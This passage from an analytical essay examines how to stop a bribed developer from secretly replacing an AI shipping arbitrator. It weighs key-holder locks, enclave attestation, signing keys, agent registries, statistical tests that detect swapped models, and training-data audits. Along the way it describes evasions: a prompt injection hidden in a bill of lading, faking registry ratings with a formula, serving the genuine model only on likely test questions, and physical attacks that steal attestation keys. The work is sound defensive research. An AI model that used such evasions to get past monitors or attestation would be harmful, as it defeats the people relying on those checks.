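These repairs can be frequent. Three mistaken changes to Claude Code caused the faults that Anthropic described, and three more changes corrected them. Anthropic made all six between 4 March and 20 April 2026, or about one every eight days. If the holders had needed five days to sign each change, each correction would have arrived five days later. A lock might have prevented some of the mistakes, but probably not the memory bug, since Anthropic's reviewers had missed it.

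One way to reduce the delay is to let the developer return to an earlier approved version without new signatures. The developer could then undo a mistake at once, and could at worst switch between versions that the key holders had already accepted. The holders would have to withdraw approval from any version with a known fault, or the developer could return to that version to exploit the fault.

Safety filters are harder to freeze. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's filters too strict at launch and planned to refine them afterwards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a general method of defeating them, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such methods completely, so it expects to keep detecting and blocking them. If the filter were frozen, a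 trick that worked once would keep working until three key holders had signed a repair. In the arbitrator's case, the trick might be an instruction to rule for the sender, hidden in a bill of lading.

The key holders could let the developer tighten a filter without their approval, provided that the filter can only hold a case for human review and can't affect the ruling. But the developer could then use the filter to delay a ruling it didn't want. The terms would have to specify who hears a held case and how soon, and the firms would be relying on that person's judgement instead of the agent's.

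If a whole-system lock worked as intended, changing the scaffold would require the same three signatures as changing the weights, and the developer's easiest way around the keys would be to use the copy it kept. To use that copy or a successor, the developer has to divert cases before they reach the enclave, which it can do as long as it controls the address where the firms send their documents.

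## Does locking the agent's name and accounts help?

The arbitrator's identity includes its name, its accounts, the address that receives the firms' documents, the key that signs its rulings, its money, any licence to arbitrate, and its record of past rulings. A developer who controls these can pass them to a successor, and the firms will go on trusting it because they think it is the same agent. If the identity stays with the locked weights, the successor has to approach the firms as an unknown agent. Locking the identity therefore helps, provided that only the approved weights can use it and the firms refuse to deal with agents they don't know.

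### What counts as the same agent?

Engineers who build long-lived agents often treat the model as a replaceable part. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define a persistent agent as

P = (I, M, B)

where I is its identity record, M its memory and B its "body", meaning its code, prompts, tools and policies. The model isn't in the formula, and neither are the server and the chat accounts. Zhao and Zhao moved a working agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and also to another machine and another chat service. It kept its identity record, its memory and its history of tasks. They don't claim that it behaved the same way afterwards.

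Under this definition, a developer could replace the arbitrator's weights, keep everything else, and truthfully say that the same agent was still hearing cases. The definition is sensible for someone who wants a personal assistant to survive a change of supplier, but the shipping firms care more about keeping the same weights than the same name.

Little is known about how much of an agent's conduct survives a change of model. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) found no earlier study that replaced an agent's model, kept its external memory and instructions fixed, and measured whether the agent still followed its rules. Even when the model hasn't changed, a familiar conversation is weak evidence that an agent has kept its assigned identity. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes agents that appeared to resume a conversation normally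 but, when asked who they were, gave the model's default identity instead of their assigned character. That study covered one family of models in one deployment.

An identifier, like a digest, is the same for every copy of the agent's files, so it can't distinguish one copy from another. Zhao and Zhao therefore add a counter that goes up each time the agent moves, and any part of the system that checks the counter will reject work from the old copy. They assume that trusted custodians authorise each move, and they say the scheme doesn't protect against a malicious copy with working passwords. In the shipping case, the developer would be the obvious custodian, but it is also the party most likely to run such a copy.

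### TEE_HEE

In October 2024, members of the AI company Nous Research and of Teleport, a project of the blockchain research firm Flashbots, tried to lock themselves out of their agent's accounts. The agent, TEE_HEE, posted on X every 30 minutes and had its own Ethereum wallet. Nous Research complained that nobody could verify the independence of earlier AI accounts, because anyone with the password could post as the agent. Even if the developers promised to forget the password, nobody could check that they had.

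So a program in an enclave took over the accounts:

1. The developers gave the program the password to an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts without a recovery address. The program checked that there was no recovery option, generated a new password and changed the old one.
2. It logged in to X through an automated browser and set a new password there too. It then linked the X account to the email account it now controlled, removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all existing sessions.
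3. The hardware signed an attestation that included the name of the X account. The program was written so that this could happen only after the password change.
4. The program obtained an access token, which let it post without using the browser.

The clean-up in the second step mattered as much as the new password. Otherwise, the developers could have used a linked phone number to reset the password, or an old session or connected app to keep posting without it.

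*truth of AI Agent*, published by Phala, the company behind the enclave software, explains how outsiders could check the attestation. They could run the same published system and compare its digests with the signed ones. But the settings file that named the program also contained secret access keys, so the developers couldn't publish it. Phala used a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing the file, that it matched the attested digest and named the right program. Outsiders still couldn't see every setting that the file passed to that program.

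Nous Research acknowledged that the enclave contained the accounts, the memory and the program that ran the agent, but not the language model. The program sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to models run by other companies, and the developers trusted OpenRouter to run the model they had asked for. If OpenRouter had run a different model, the account and the attestation would have looked the same.

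The lock was also temporary. Seven days after launch, the program was due to print the passwords to a log so the developers could recover the account or give it to another AI. Until then, they could still stop the agent by unplugging the single machine it ran on. Staff at X or Cock.li could presumably have reset a password, though Nous Research doesn't discuss this.

These were reasonable choices for a social experiment. But they locked TEE_HEE's identity and not its model, which is the reverse of how the arbitrator in its enclave is set up. An enclave can also make an identity easier to pass around. Account-Link's *teleport gramine rs* describes a related project that turns access to an X account into a token, which the owner can sell, lend or give away. So even if nobody has the password, the program may let other people use the account.

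### Putting the name and the weights in one enclave

For the arbitrator, the program that runs the approved weights could also generate a signing key that never leaves the enclave. The attestation would include the matching public key, so the firms could check the signature on each ruling and refuse to be bound by any ruling without a valid signature. This is simpler than taking over an X account because nobody has held the key before, so there are no old sessions to close, and no platform can reset it.

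A successor or a kept copy on another machine couldn't sign its rulings, so any firm that checked for a signature would detect it at the first ruling. Near-certain detection would raise the kept copy's expected cost in the earlier table from $21 million to about $101 million, and the successor's from $40 million to about $120 million. Both exceed the $50 million gain. A scaffold change would still cost only $10.1 million, because the enclave would sign whatever the locked model decided under the altered instructions. The signing key therefore works best together with a lock on the whole system.

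Money and licences are harder to tie to the weights. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that AI agents are not legal entities, so a bank account or a licence has to belong to a person or a company. A cryptocurrency wallet is a partial exception, because whoever has its private key can spend the money.

### Which chain was Ethereum?

A signing key identifies the arbitrator only to people who accept it as the arbitrator's key. When Ethereum split in 2016, users had to choose between two networks, and all their keys worked on both.

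Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of accounts and payments kept by many computers, and it also runs programs that control money. Investors had put about $150 million into one of these programs, a fund called The DAO. In June 2016 someone used a flaw in it to take ether, Ethereum's currency, worth roughly $50 million. The fund's rules prevented the thief from withdrawing the money for several weeks. On 20 July, before that delay ended, most of the network adopted software that moved the money to a new program, from which the investors could reclaim it. Ethereum's ordinary rules didn't allow anyone to make that transfer. A minority refused the new software and continued with the unaltered record, under the name Ethereum Classic.

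Both chains had the same history up to the split, so the same private keys controlled the same accounts on each. The keys therefore could not settle which chain was the real Ethereum. Following the original rules did not settle it either, since the chain that followed them lost the name. The Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit behind much of the software, supported the altered chain, as did most exchanges, wallet makers and users.

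Like Ethereum Classic, the shipping arbitrator could remain provably unchanged while a successor takes its name and all its cases. The developer owns the brand and runs the website, which gives it at least as much influence as the foundation had. But there are only two firms, so they can reach an agreement more easily than Ethereum's users could. Before any dispute arises, they can agree in writing that the arbitrator is whichever system holds a particular signing key, regardless of which system the developer advertises.

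The comparison also has limits. The Ethereum fork was public, and many people supported it because it returned stolen money. A developer that openly replaced a faulty arbitrator might have an equally good reason and deserve the same support, but one that makes the swap secretly doesn't give the firms a choice.

### Registering an agent

Several proposals would give agents public identifiers, so that strangers could look them up before doing business with them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes an agent ID as a unique identifier for one running instance of an agent. Certificates and the legal identity of a responsible person or company can be attached to it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes an identity that links the operator, the service address, the model or software version, authority over the wallet, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. If the firms could rely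 on the version in such a record, a successor couldn't take over the identity without a visible change.

The largest working example is ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It went live on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains by 13 May. Each agent has a numbered token that points to a file, which describes the agent and lists the addresses where clients can reach it. Clients leave feedback under the agent's number.

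The owner can point the token to a different file or transfer it to someone else, and the feedback stays with the token's number. A developer that owned the arbitrator's token could list a successor in the arbitrator's place and keep the good reviews. The key holders could prevent this by putting the token in a shared contract that needs three signatures for any change. But the file would still list a web address, and the developer would still decide which system answers there.

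The reviews aren't reliable yet. Xiong and colleagues studied three blockchains and found that reviewers didn't have to show they had ever used the agent. Leaving feedback cost about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. On Base, 90.6 per cent of reviewers showed signs of being fake identities acting together, and without their feedback, 86.8 per cent of the rated agents there had no valid reviews left. The researchers also found that only 3 to 15 per cent of registered agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file that listed a service.

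A single review can also move an agent's average to almost any value. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, someone who wants the average to be τ submits

(n + 1)τ − nm

If an agent has three ratings that average 20, raising its average to 90 takes a fourth rating of 4 × 90 − 3 × 20 = 300. The registry accepts this because it doesn't limit ratings to 100. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. A developer looking for an excuse to retire the locked arbitrator could ruin its score this way. The registry doesn't let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can open another wallet and rate the agent from there.

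The standard's designers warn against using the plain average and expect others to build better scores from the raw feedback. Xiong and colleagues reply that those scores would still depend on feedback that is easy to fake.

### Coming back under a new name

A bad reputation doesn't deter anyone who can easily abandon it. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) observes that a registry entry is only as meaningful as the cost of creating one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people.

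Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can cheat once and then start again. Its reputation depends on how good its ratings are and on how long and solid its record is. Together these determine v, the value of the business that clients entrust to it. Leaving aside the cost of good service, the agent earns the following in one period, in simplified notation:

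- If it is honest, it earns *fv*, where *f* is its fee as a share of the business.
- If it cheats, it earns (*θ* − *s*)*v* − *k*, where *θ* is the share it can take, *s* is the share it has deposited as a stake and now forfeits, and *k* is the cost of starting again.

As an invented example, suppose the arbitrator handles disputes worth $200 million for a 2 per cent fee, cheating could bring in 25 per cent, and starting again costs $6 million. Without a stake, the arbitrator earns $4 million by being honest and $50 million − $6 million = $44 million by cheating. A stake of $40 million would make the two equal. In practice the stake would have to be slightly larger, because an honest agent also bears the cost of tying up the money.

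This comparison leaves out future business, which a reputation is supposed to protect. A better reputation gives the agent more to lose later, but it also increases *v*, and so the amount the agent can take now. Gatta and colleagues conclude that reputation may not deter an agent that can easily replace its identity and quickly rebuild trust.

Rebuilding a record can take months. In the paper's model, the solidity of the record is a running average. If each month's dealings count for a tenth of it, a newcomer needs at least seven months to get halfway to a full record, even if every month goes as well as possible. A lock that ties the old identity to the old weights would impose this delay on every successor. But a developer that secretly puts a successor behind the old name avoids the delay and, as long as nobody notices, forfeits no stake.

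Reid and colleagues recommend tying every agent to a verified person, so that others can see when several identities belong to the same person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that a trusted intermediary could keep the person's name private and disclose it only when needed, such as in legal proceedings. This would stop a disgraced developer from returning as an unknown. It would do much less about a well-known developer with a good reputation, which can vouch for its new arbitrator, so the firms would hardly see the new one as a stranger.

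### A promise about the role

The developer could instead make its promise about whatever system arbitrates between the two firms. The same terms would then cover a successor, a kept copy and a model bought from another company. This is closer to what the firms want than a promise about a file, but the terms have to define the arbitrator's role.

If the developer writes the definition of the agent's role, it can move work outside that definition. It might call the successor a "claims adviser" whose recommendations the locked arbitrator always adopts, or limit the arbitrator to claims under $10,000. The firms would do better to define the role by its effect, so that it covers any system whose output determines who pays. Changes to the definition would then need three signatures, as changes to the weights do.

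The terms must also specify how closely a new arbitrator has to match the old one. The holders can check a file against its digest, but they can't check an arbitrator's judgment that way. They could test a proposed successor on 400 past cases and require the same result in 99 per cent of them. A successor that changed only the four most valuable rulings would still pass. Weighting the cases by value would catch this, but the developer could train a successor to do well on the test cases if it had seen them, so the holders would also need cases it hadn't seen.

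Someone has to keep track of who currently fills the role. The maritime arbitration institute could publish the arbitrator's public key, and the firms could agree to accept only rulings signed with the published key. The developer could propose a successor, but it would take three holders to appoint one, and the old key would stop counting before the new one became valid. The holders would then have a say over the successor, as a legislature may have over the next central banker. (How far a court would enforce such an arrangement depends on contract and company law.)

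Removing a key is more delicate. The institute must be able to act quickly if someone breaks into the enclave and steals the key, but removing it also stops the arbitrator from ruling, which is an override. A developer could then stop the agent by corrupting only the institute, if the institute could remove the key alone. But if removal required three holders, a thief might keep signing rulings for days while they conferred. A reasonable compromise would be to let the institute suspend the key alone for two days and require three signatures for anything longer.

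The institute might also do its job badly. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, later TrustArc, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found the certified websites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. An institute that depends on the developer for its fees could become similarly careless about whom it lists.

Even a careful institute can only say which system should be ruling, so the firms have to check that this system is the one in use. The firm that bribed the developer has no reason to do so.

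## Can those who deal with the agent tell that it has been swapped?

A single honest firm can stop a swapped arbitrator by checking which system it has reached, both before sending its documents and before accepting a ruling. The firm that paid the bribe will skip the check, but a ruling between two firms has little effect if one of them can refuse it. The contract has to make the check a condition of every binding ruling and provide a fallback, such as a human arbitrator at the maritime institute. Without a fallback, a firm with forty ruined containers may accept the replacement's ruling anyway.

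The check's value depends on what the firm can see. An enclave gives it signed evidence from the hardware. A firm that sees only the text of the rulings has to rely on statistical tests, which often detect a switch to a cheaper model but would probably miss a few biased rulings.

### An attested connection

The developer runs the deployment channel, the path by which the firms' documents reach the arbitrator. An attested connection lets a firm use that channel without trusting it, much as one can send a locked box through the post. It takes four steps:

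1. When the enclave starts, the hardware measures the software, which means that it computes a digest of what it loads. For the arbitrator, this has to cover the weights and the approved parts of the scaffold.
2. The program in the enclave generates a secret key and a matching public key. The hardware signs a statement that contains both the measurement and the public key.
3. The firm's own software traces the signature back to the chip's manufacturer and looks for the measurement in a public log of approved software.
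4. If the measurement is there, the firm's software encrypts the documents with the public key and sends them. If it isn't, the firm sends nothing.

The statement has to include the enclave's public key. Otherwise the developer could forward a genuine statement from the locked enclave and then send the documents to a successor. With the key included, the developer can still send the encrypted documents to any machine, but only the enclave can read them.

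The log is a list that its operator can add to but cannot rewrite without being detected. Suppose its digest starts at 0, and each new entry changes the digest to 3 times the old one plus the entry, modulo 17. Entries of 5, 9 and 2 give digests of 5, 7 and 6. If the operator later replaces the 5 with a 6, the last digest becomes 15, and anyone who wrote down the old one will notice. This toy formula is easy to cheat, but real logs use digests for which nobody knows how to find a second list with the same digest. The two firms should also compare digests with each other, in case the operator shows each of them a different log.

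Two firms using one unchanging program could write its digest into their contract instead of using a log. A log becomes useful when the key holders keep approving repairs to the scaffold, or when an agent has thousands of counterparties. It would also have helped in July 2025, when Grok was following instructions that weren't among xAI's published prompts. If xAI had measured the prompts and users' software had checked them, the software would have detected the mismatch at the first connection.

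### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has built such a channel for ordinary consumers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduced the system in 2024 as a way to run larger AI models than an iPhone can, without giving others access to the user's data. Willison (2024) quotes its central rule that devices send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build and record the releases in an append-only log. It also released tools that, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, let outside researchers both study and verify the system.

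Apple promises privacy but remains free to change the software. Once it lists a new build in the log, phones can send data to that build. Researchers can use the log to find out what changed, but they can't veto the change. The shipping firms need a stricter rule, under which their software accepts a log entry only if three key holders have signed it.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security company, argued that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple also writes the software on the phone that checks the attestation. A user who distrusts Apple therefore gets less protection than the four steps suggest, although a false attestation would cause a serious scandal if researchers discovered it.

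In 2026 Apple began running some of this work outside its own data centres. According to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026), the new arrangement combines Nvidia's protections on the AI chips, Intel's on the ordinary processors and a Google security chip. Google Cloud says the underlying software is open source. Trusting the servers now means trusting other companies' hardware as well as Apple's software, but Apple still supplies the phone.

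The shipping firms can do better on this point because they can choose their own software. If they submitted documents through the developer's web page, the developer could remove the check on the day of an important case, and only for the firm it meant to cheat. The arbitration institute could instead supply the checking program, and each firm could decide when to update it.

The arbitrator also can't easily copy Private Cloud Compute's "non-targetability", which Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists among the system's core requirements. It means roughly that an attacker should be unable to single out one user's requests without attacking the system broadly. To get the same protection, the arbitrator would have to keep the developer from learning which cases to divert, such as a $10 million case rather than a $10,000 one. But the bribing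 firm is a party to the case and has the other side's documents, so it can tell the developer which case it is.

### When a firm sees only the answers

Few AI services offer their customers anything like this. A customer usually names a model, pays for it and receives text, which sometimes comes from a different model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers of well-known models. Of the 24 models they tested from three of these services, 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82 per cent through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues say that such results don't prove intent, and that a service that passes once may change its model later.

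Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models usually named only their family and developer, and often claimed another identity when instructed to. The researchers also trained classifiers to distinguish a model's answers from those of a quantized version, which uses less memory for each weight and is cheaper to run. The classifiers did no better than chance.

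Statistical tests compare many answers at once. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected one set of answers from a trusted copy of the model and another from the service. Their best test counts the positions at which two answers have the same word or character, and computes

average matches within the trusted set + average matches within the service's set − 2 × average matches between the sets

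Suppose the trusted model always answers "carrier pays" and the service always answers "carrier liable". Two answers from the same set share both words, and two from different sets share one, so the result is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. If both always gave the same answer, the result would be 2 + 2 − 2 × 2 = 0. Real answers vary, so the tester also calculates how large a difference could arise by chance.

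The test caught quantized or watermarked models in a median of 77.4 per cent of trials, using 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Some of these results may have innocent causes, such as a provider changing the model to save memory without disclosing it.

The test did much worse against a service that mixes answers from two models. When Cai and colleagues replaced only 20 per cent of a model's answers with those of a quantized version, the test flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest one.

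Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, have since made a large improvement on this problem. They run the claimed model themselves and measure how surprising it finds each answer the service returns, where an unlikely word counts as more surprising:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Honest services use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. These differences tend to shift the scores of all the answers together. Mei and colleagues therefore pick the temperature at which the scores balance out, then count the answers that still score above 3. They flag the service if that count is higher than honest settings would normally produce.

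The experiment covered two models and 143,955 answers from real services. With 200 answers per audit, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent for each of 26 ordinary honest services. When 10 per cent of the answers came from another model, the median detection rate over 16 combinations of model and settings was 99 per cent. But the test failed almost completely for one combination, in which the substitutes were long answers from the previous version of the same model, served by its own developer. The detection rate there never rose above 7 per cent, even when a quarter of the answers were substitutes.

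*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only a trusted service to compare against. The test asks a model to choose a letter, number or colour from a list, and repeats each of five questions 50 times. Models pick some options more often than others even when they are supposed to choose at random. In an invented example, a trusted model picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 attempts, while the suspect service picks it in 20 of 50. A difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 200 audits. The test combines the evidence from all five questions, giving most weight to the largest differences.

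The test was tried on 240 complete swaps among 16 models. For the four models examined most closely, more than 99.5 per cent of its decisions were correct, and each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. The test also flagged some changes to the instructions or settings, which it can't distinguish from a new model. This would help the shipping firms, because they also object to unauthorised scaffold changes.

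| Test | What the tester needs | Share of answers replaced | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | trusted answers to the same prompts | 100% | 77.4% (median) |
| The same test, repeated by Cai and colleagues | trusted answers to the same prompts | 20% | about 5%, the same as chance |
| Mei and colleagues, 200 answers | the claimed model's weights | 10% | 99% (median), but 0% in the worst case |
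| Miao and colleagues, 250 answers | a trusted service | 100% | nearly always, for the four models examined most closely |

The firms don't have the arbitrator's weights, so they couldn't run Mei and colleagues' test themselves. They could instead record the arbitrator's answers on the day they sign and use these as the trusted set, as Gao and colleagues suggest for finding changes over time.

### A few tilted rulings

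These tests are best at catching a supplier that wants to save money, because it has to replace a large share of its answers. Replacing 1 per cent of them can't reduce its costs by more than 1 per cent. But in the earlier example, a bribed developer needs to tamper with only four of the arbitrator's 400 rulings, because those four account for most of the money.

A random batch of 200 rulings would contain two tilted ones on average. Mei and colleagues' test gave a warning only above five to eight unusual answers, depending on the model and settings, so two tilted rulings would rarely be enough on their own, even if both looked very odd. They may not look odd at all, because the test measures whether the wording is typical of the model, and a ruling for the wrong firm can use typical wording.

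The results of the cases aren't much help either. If all four large cases were close, a fair arbitrator would still decide all of them against the honest firm one time in 16. After losing all four, the firm would be suspicious but couldn't prove anything.

The one piece of evidence on the other side comes from Gao and colleagues, who fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and found that its continuations of Wikipedia articles changed too. Their test detected the change more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples. A developer that fine-tunes the arbitrator to favour one firm may therefore also change its answers in cases that have nothing to do with that firm. But the firms would detect this only if the altered model also answered their test questions, and the developer could have the original model answer those instead.

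The firms could disguise their test questions by submitting invented disputes that look valuable, then submitting them again with the names swapped. This would catch a simple rule, such as always favouring one firm in cases above $10 million. The test would fail if the bribing firm told the developer which disputes were real. Cai and colleagues describe a general version of this evasion, in which a provider recognises likely test questions and uses the genuine model only for those. Miao and colleagues list it among the problems they have yet to solve.

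Statistical tests are therefore a poor substitute for attestation in the arbitrator's case. They are still worth running, since they cost only a few cents and could expose a developer that has carelessly replaced the whole system.

### Signed records and proofs

The firms could ask for a signed record with each ruling instead of inferring which model wrote it. In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposes a chain of signatures that links every output to a model version, its training data and the configuration in which it ran. Sharif submitted the proposal as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is not a standard, and its stated expiry date was 2 October 2026.

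A signature is only as trustworthy as whoever holds the key. If the developer signs the records on an ordinary server, it can put the locked model's version number on a successor's ruling. The signed record would still help if an employee later disclosed the swap, because others could then prove that the developer had made a false statement instead of only suspecting it. In the earlier rule, signing therefore raises the penalty *L* more than the chance of detection *p*.

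Another draft, the IETF's *AIR v1* (2026), has an enclave issue a receipt for each answer, so the recipient doesn't have to rely on the developer's word. The receipt links the model, input and output to evidence about the machine. A later version adds that the recipient still has to verify the machine's attestation separately. The arbitrator's signed rulings would work in much the same way.

The developer could leave the receipt out. The IETF's *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* and the IETF draft that replaced it both address responses that carry no proof of their origin. The replacement borrows from email authentication. A provider publishes, under its own web domain, whether it seals every response, so a recipient can tell that a seal is missing. The two firms don't need this if they already refuse unsigned rulings.

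A cryptographic proof of inference would remove the need to trust an enclave. The developer publishes a digest of the weights and, for each ruling, computes a proof that those weights produce that output from that input. Anyone can check the proof, and if it is zero-knowledge, they learn nothing else about the weights. The proof would have to cover the sampling too, or the developer could rerun a case until it liked the ruling.

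The difficulty is that producing the proof takes a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image classifier. Researchers have since designed proof systems for language models, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large models as substantial. This is far too slow for a chatbot, but an arbitrator could produce proofs afterwards, and only for rulings that a firm challenges. Several days of computing might be acceptable in a $10 million case.

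### What an enclave can't rule out

An enclave is far cheaper for everyday use, but the firms have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. That is a good trade in a container dispute, since Intel and Nvidia have no stake in who pays for water-damaged cargo.

But the developer may have the machine in its own building. In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that broke the protection of Intel or AMD enclaves using fairly inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory. In two of them, the researchers recovered keys used for attestation. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to protect against such physical attacks. That position is reasonable for a cloud company whose customers trust its physical security, but the main threat to the shipping firms is a developer with physical access to the machine.

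A developer with a working attestation key could sign a false statement for any machine. The firm's software would trace the signature to the manufacturer, find the approved measurement and send the documents to a successor. The assumption of near-certain detection for the signed rulings would no longer hold. If the chance of detection fell back to 20 per cent, the kept copy would again have an expected cost of about $21 million plus the cost of the attack, against a gain of $50 million.

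The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only after someone discovers the theft. A better precaution is to keep the server somewhere the developer can't enter, such as the bank's premises or a cloud company's data centre, and to accept attestations only from that server. The firms would then have to worry about the host's staff, whom the developer would have to bribe separately. Combining several manufacturers' chips helps if an attacker has to defeat all of them, but each additional chip adds a risk if defeating any one is enough.

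A genuine attestation only identifies the software that ran. Neither it nor the statistical tests, which compare the arbitrator with an earlier version of itself, can show that the arbitrator is fair. The firms have to judge that before they sign, by trying it on old cases and examining how the developer trained it. Attestation makes this work more useful, because the results continue to apply to the same weights and scaffold for the whole two years. But if the developer had already trained the arbitrator to favour one firm in rare, valuable cases, and the firms' trials missed it, the arbitrator would pass every later check and the override keys would help keep the biased arbitrator in place.

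## Can data, computing power and company rules be locked too?

To replace the arbitrator, the developer needs data to train a successor, chips to run it on, and company rules that allow the swap. The key holders could try to lock all three. They can lock data created after the parties sign, but not text that anyone can download. Chips that can enforce a commitment against their owner are still years away, and they would be more effective against a frontier training run than against the fine-tuning of a container arbitrator. Company rules can cover any kind of successor, but the people who write them can usually change them.

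### Locking the case log

Nobody can lock public text, because nobody has the only copy. Many companies and universities have downloaded large parts of the internet, and the law on damaged cargo is in any law library. The arbitrator's own records, such as case files, rulings and the notes the agent keeps between cases, can be locked because they are created inside the enclave. The enclave's program can encrypt them under the holders' key before storing them, so that the developer never has a readable version. An escrow agent, a third party that releases what it holds only on agreed terms, could store the encrypted records and require three signatures to release them.

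This works only for data the developer has never held. Suppose it paid lawyers to write 5,000 sample rulings for training the original arbitrator. Placing those rulings in escrow won't stop the developer from using them again, because nobody can prove it kept no copy, as with the weights. The deposit would still provide a record of what the developer claimed to have trained on.

If the agent's log is locked, a successor can't train on the good examples in it, and stored experience made one of the Atari players much easier to rebuild. The successor also can't use the agent's accumulated memory, such as how it settled an ambiguous clause last year. The key holders could release both the examples and the memory to a successor they approve, which gives the developer a reason to seek their approval.

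But each of the two shipping firms has every ruling and the documents from both sides. The firm that pays the bribe can therefore hand over nearly the whole log, except for the arbitrator's private notes. The lock would work better for an agent with thousands of clients, each of whom sees only its own cases. Even then, the developer could use published awards or have a capable model write invented disputes, and it may need only a few hundred good examples.

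### Proving what a model learned from

If the holders can't lock data, they could ask the developer to prove which data it used. They might then learn, before anyone signs, that the arbitrator's training included examples favouring one firm. They could also demand such a proof for every successor they are asked to approve.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes that tests on a finished model can't reliably confirm or rule out that it was trained on a particular record. The developer therefore has to commit to the data before training.

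Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to do this. The developer gives an auditor the data, the training code and the checkpoints from the training run. The method has three parts:

1. Before training, the developer computes a digest of the data and uses it to generate both the random starting weights and the order in which the model reads the data. Changing one bit of the data changes both. This makes it very hard to start from a finished model and invent an innocent data set that would have produced it.
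2. The auditor checks whether each checkpoint fits the text that the model supposedly read just before it. Models predict text they have just read slightly better than similar text they haven't. The measure is the average loss on unseen text minus the loss on the claimed text, where "loss" is a score for how badly the model predicts. If the two losses are 3.0 and 2.8, the difference is 0.2. It should jump right after the model reads the text and then fade.
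3. The auditor repeats the training between a few checkpoints, especially where the weights moved unusually far, and compares the results.

The new tests in this method need about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training run, not counting the repeated training. Choi and colleagues tried them on a small language model, GPT-2, and caught invented checkpoints, two training runs spliced together, and data the developer claimed to have used but had skipped.

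Secret additions are harder to catch, because the auditor can't test for text it doesn't know about. The researchers divided the training into 18 segments and added undeclared text to one of them, either 50 per cent more of the same kind or 5 per cent of computer code. The second test didn't detect the addition, but the weights changed suspiciously much, and repeating the segment confirmed it. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection. The shipping firms should worry about this, since a small set of slanted rulings might be enough to bias the arbitrator. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which the training data doesn't exist in advance, and developers now rely on reinforcement learning for much of an agent's training.

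In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every update to the weights instead of occasional checkpoints. For each update, a program on the developer's machine stores a digest of the data and short fingerprints of the training state before and after. Each update has to begin where the previous one ended. The program also repeats some updates chosen at random.

The fingerprint of the weights is a much smaller set of numbers calculated from them. For example, if a model had only two weights, (3, 5), its fingerprint could be 1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 13. Changing only one weight would change the fingerprint, but changing both to (5, 4) would keep it at 13. In a real model, a change that leaves the fingerprint intact has to involve many weights at once. Liu and Sharma also tried to train a model to behave differently while keeping its fingerprint, but every meaningful change still showed up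 in the fingerprint.

For a model with 2 billion weights, the system slowed training by at most 19 per cent and increased memory use by at most 11 per cent. When it repeated 1 per cent of updates, it was nearly certain to catch undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research found sufficient to corrupt a model.

The holders may care about smaller amounts of tampering. If the program repeats each update with a probability of 1 per cent, a developer who tampers with k updates escapes detection with probability 0.99 to the power of k. That is less than 1 per cent for 500 tampered updates, but about 82 per cent for 20. Repeating a fifth of all updates would reduce the chance of missing all 20 to about 1 per cent, but would take much more computing power.

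The holders would also have to trust the program. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or alter it, even though it runs on the developer's own machine and only disguised code protects it. That may be good enough for the academic leaderboard they built, but a developer with $50 million at stake would try harder to tamper with it. A zero-knowledge proof of the training would remove this assumption, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes such proofs as still at the prototype stage. In ZkAudit, one of the systems it surveys, the developer commits to the data and the weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then request calculations on the hidden data. For example, the firms might ask how many of the sample rulings favoured each side, without seeing any of them.

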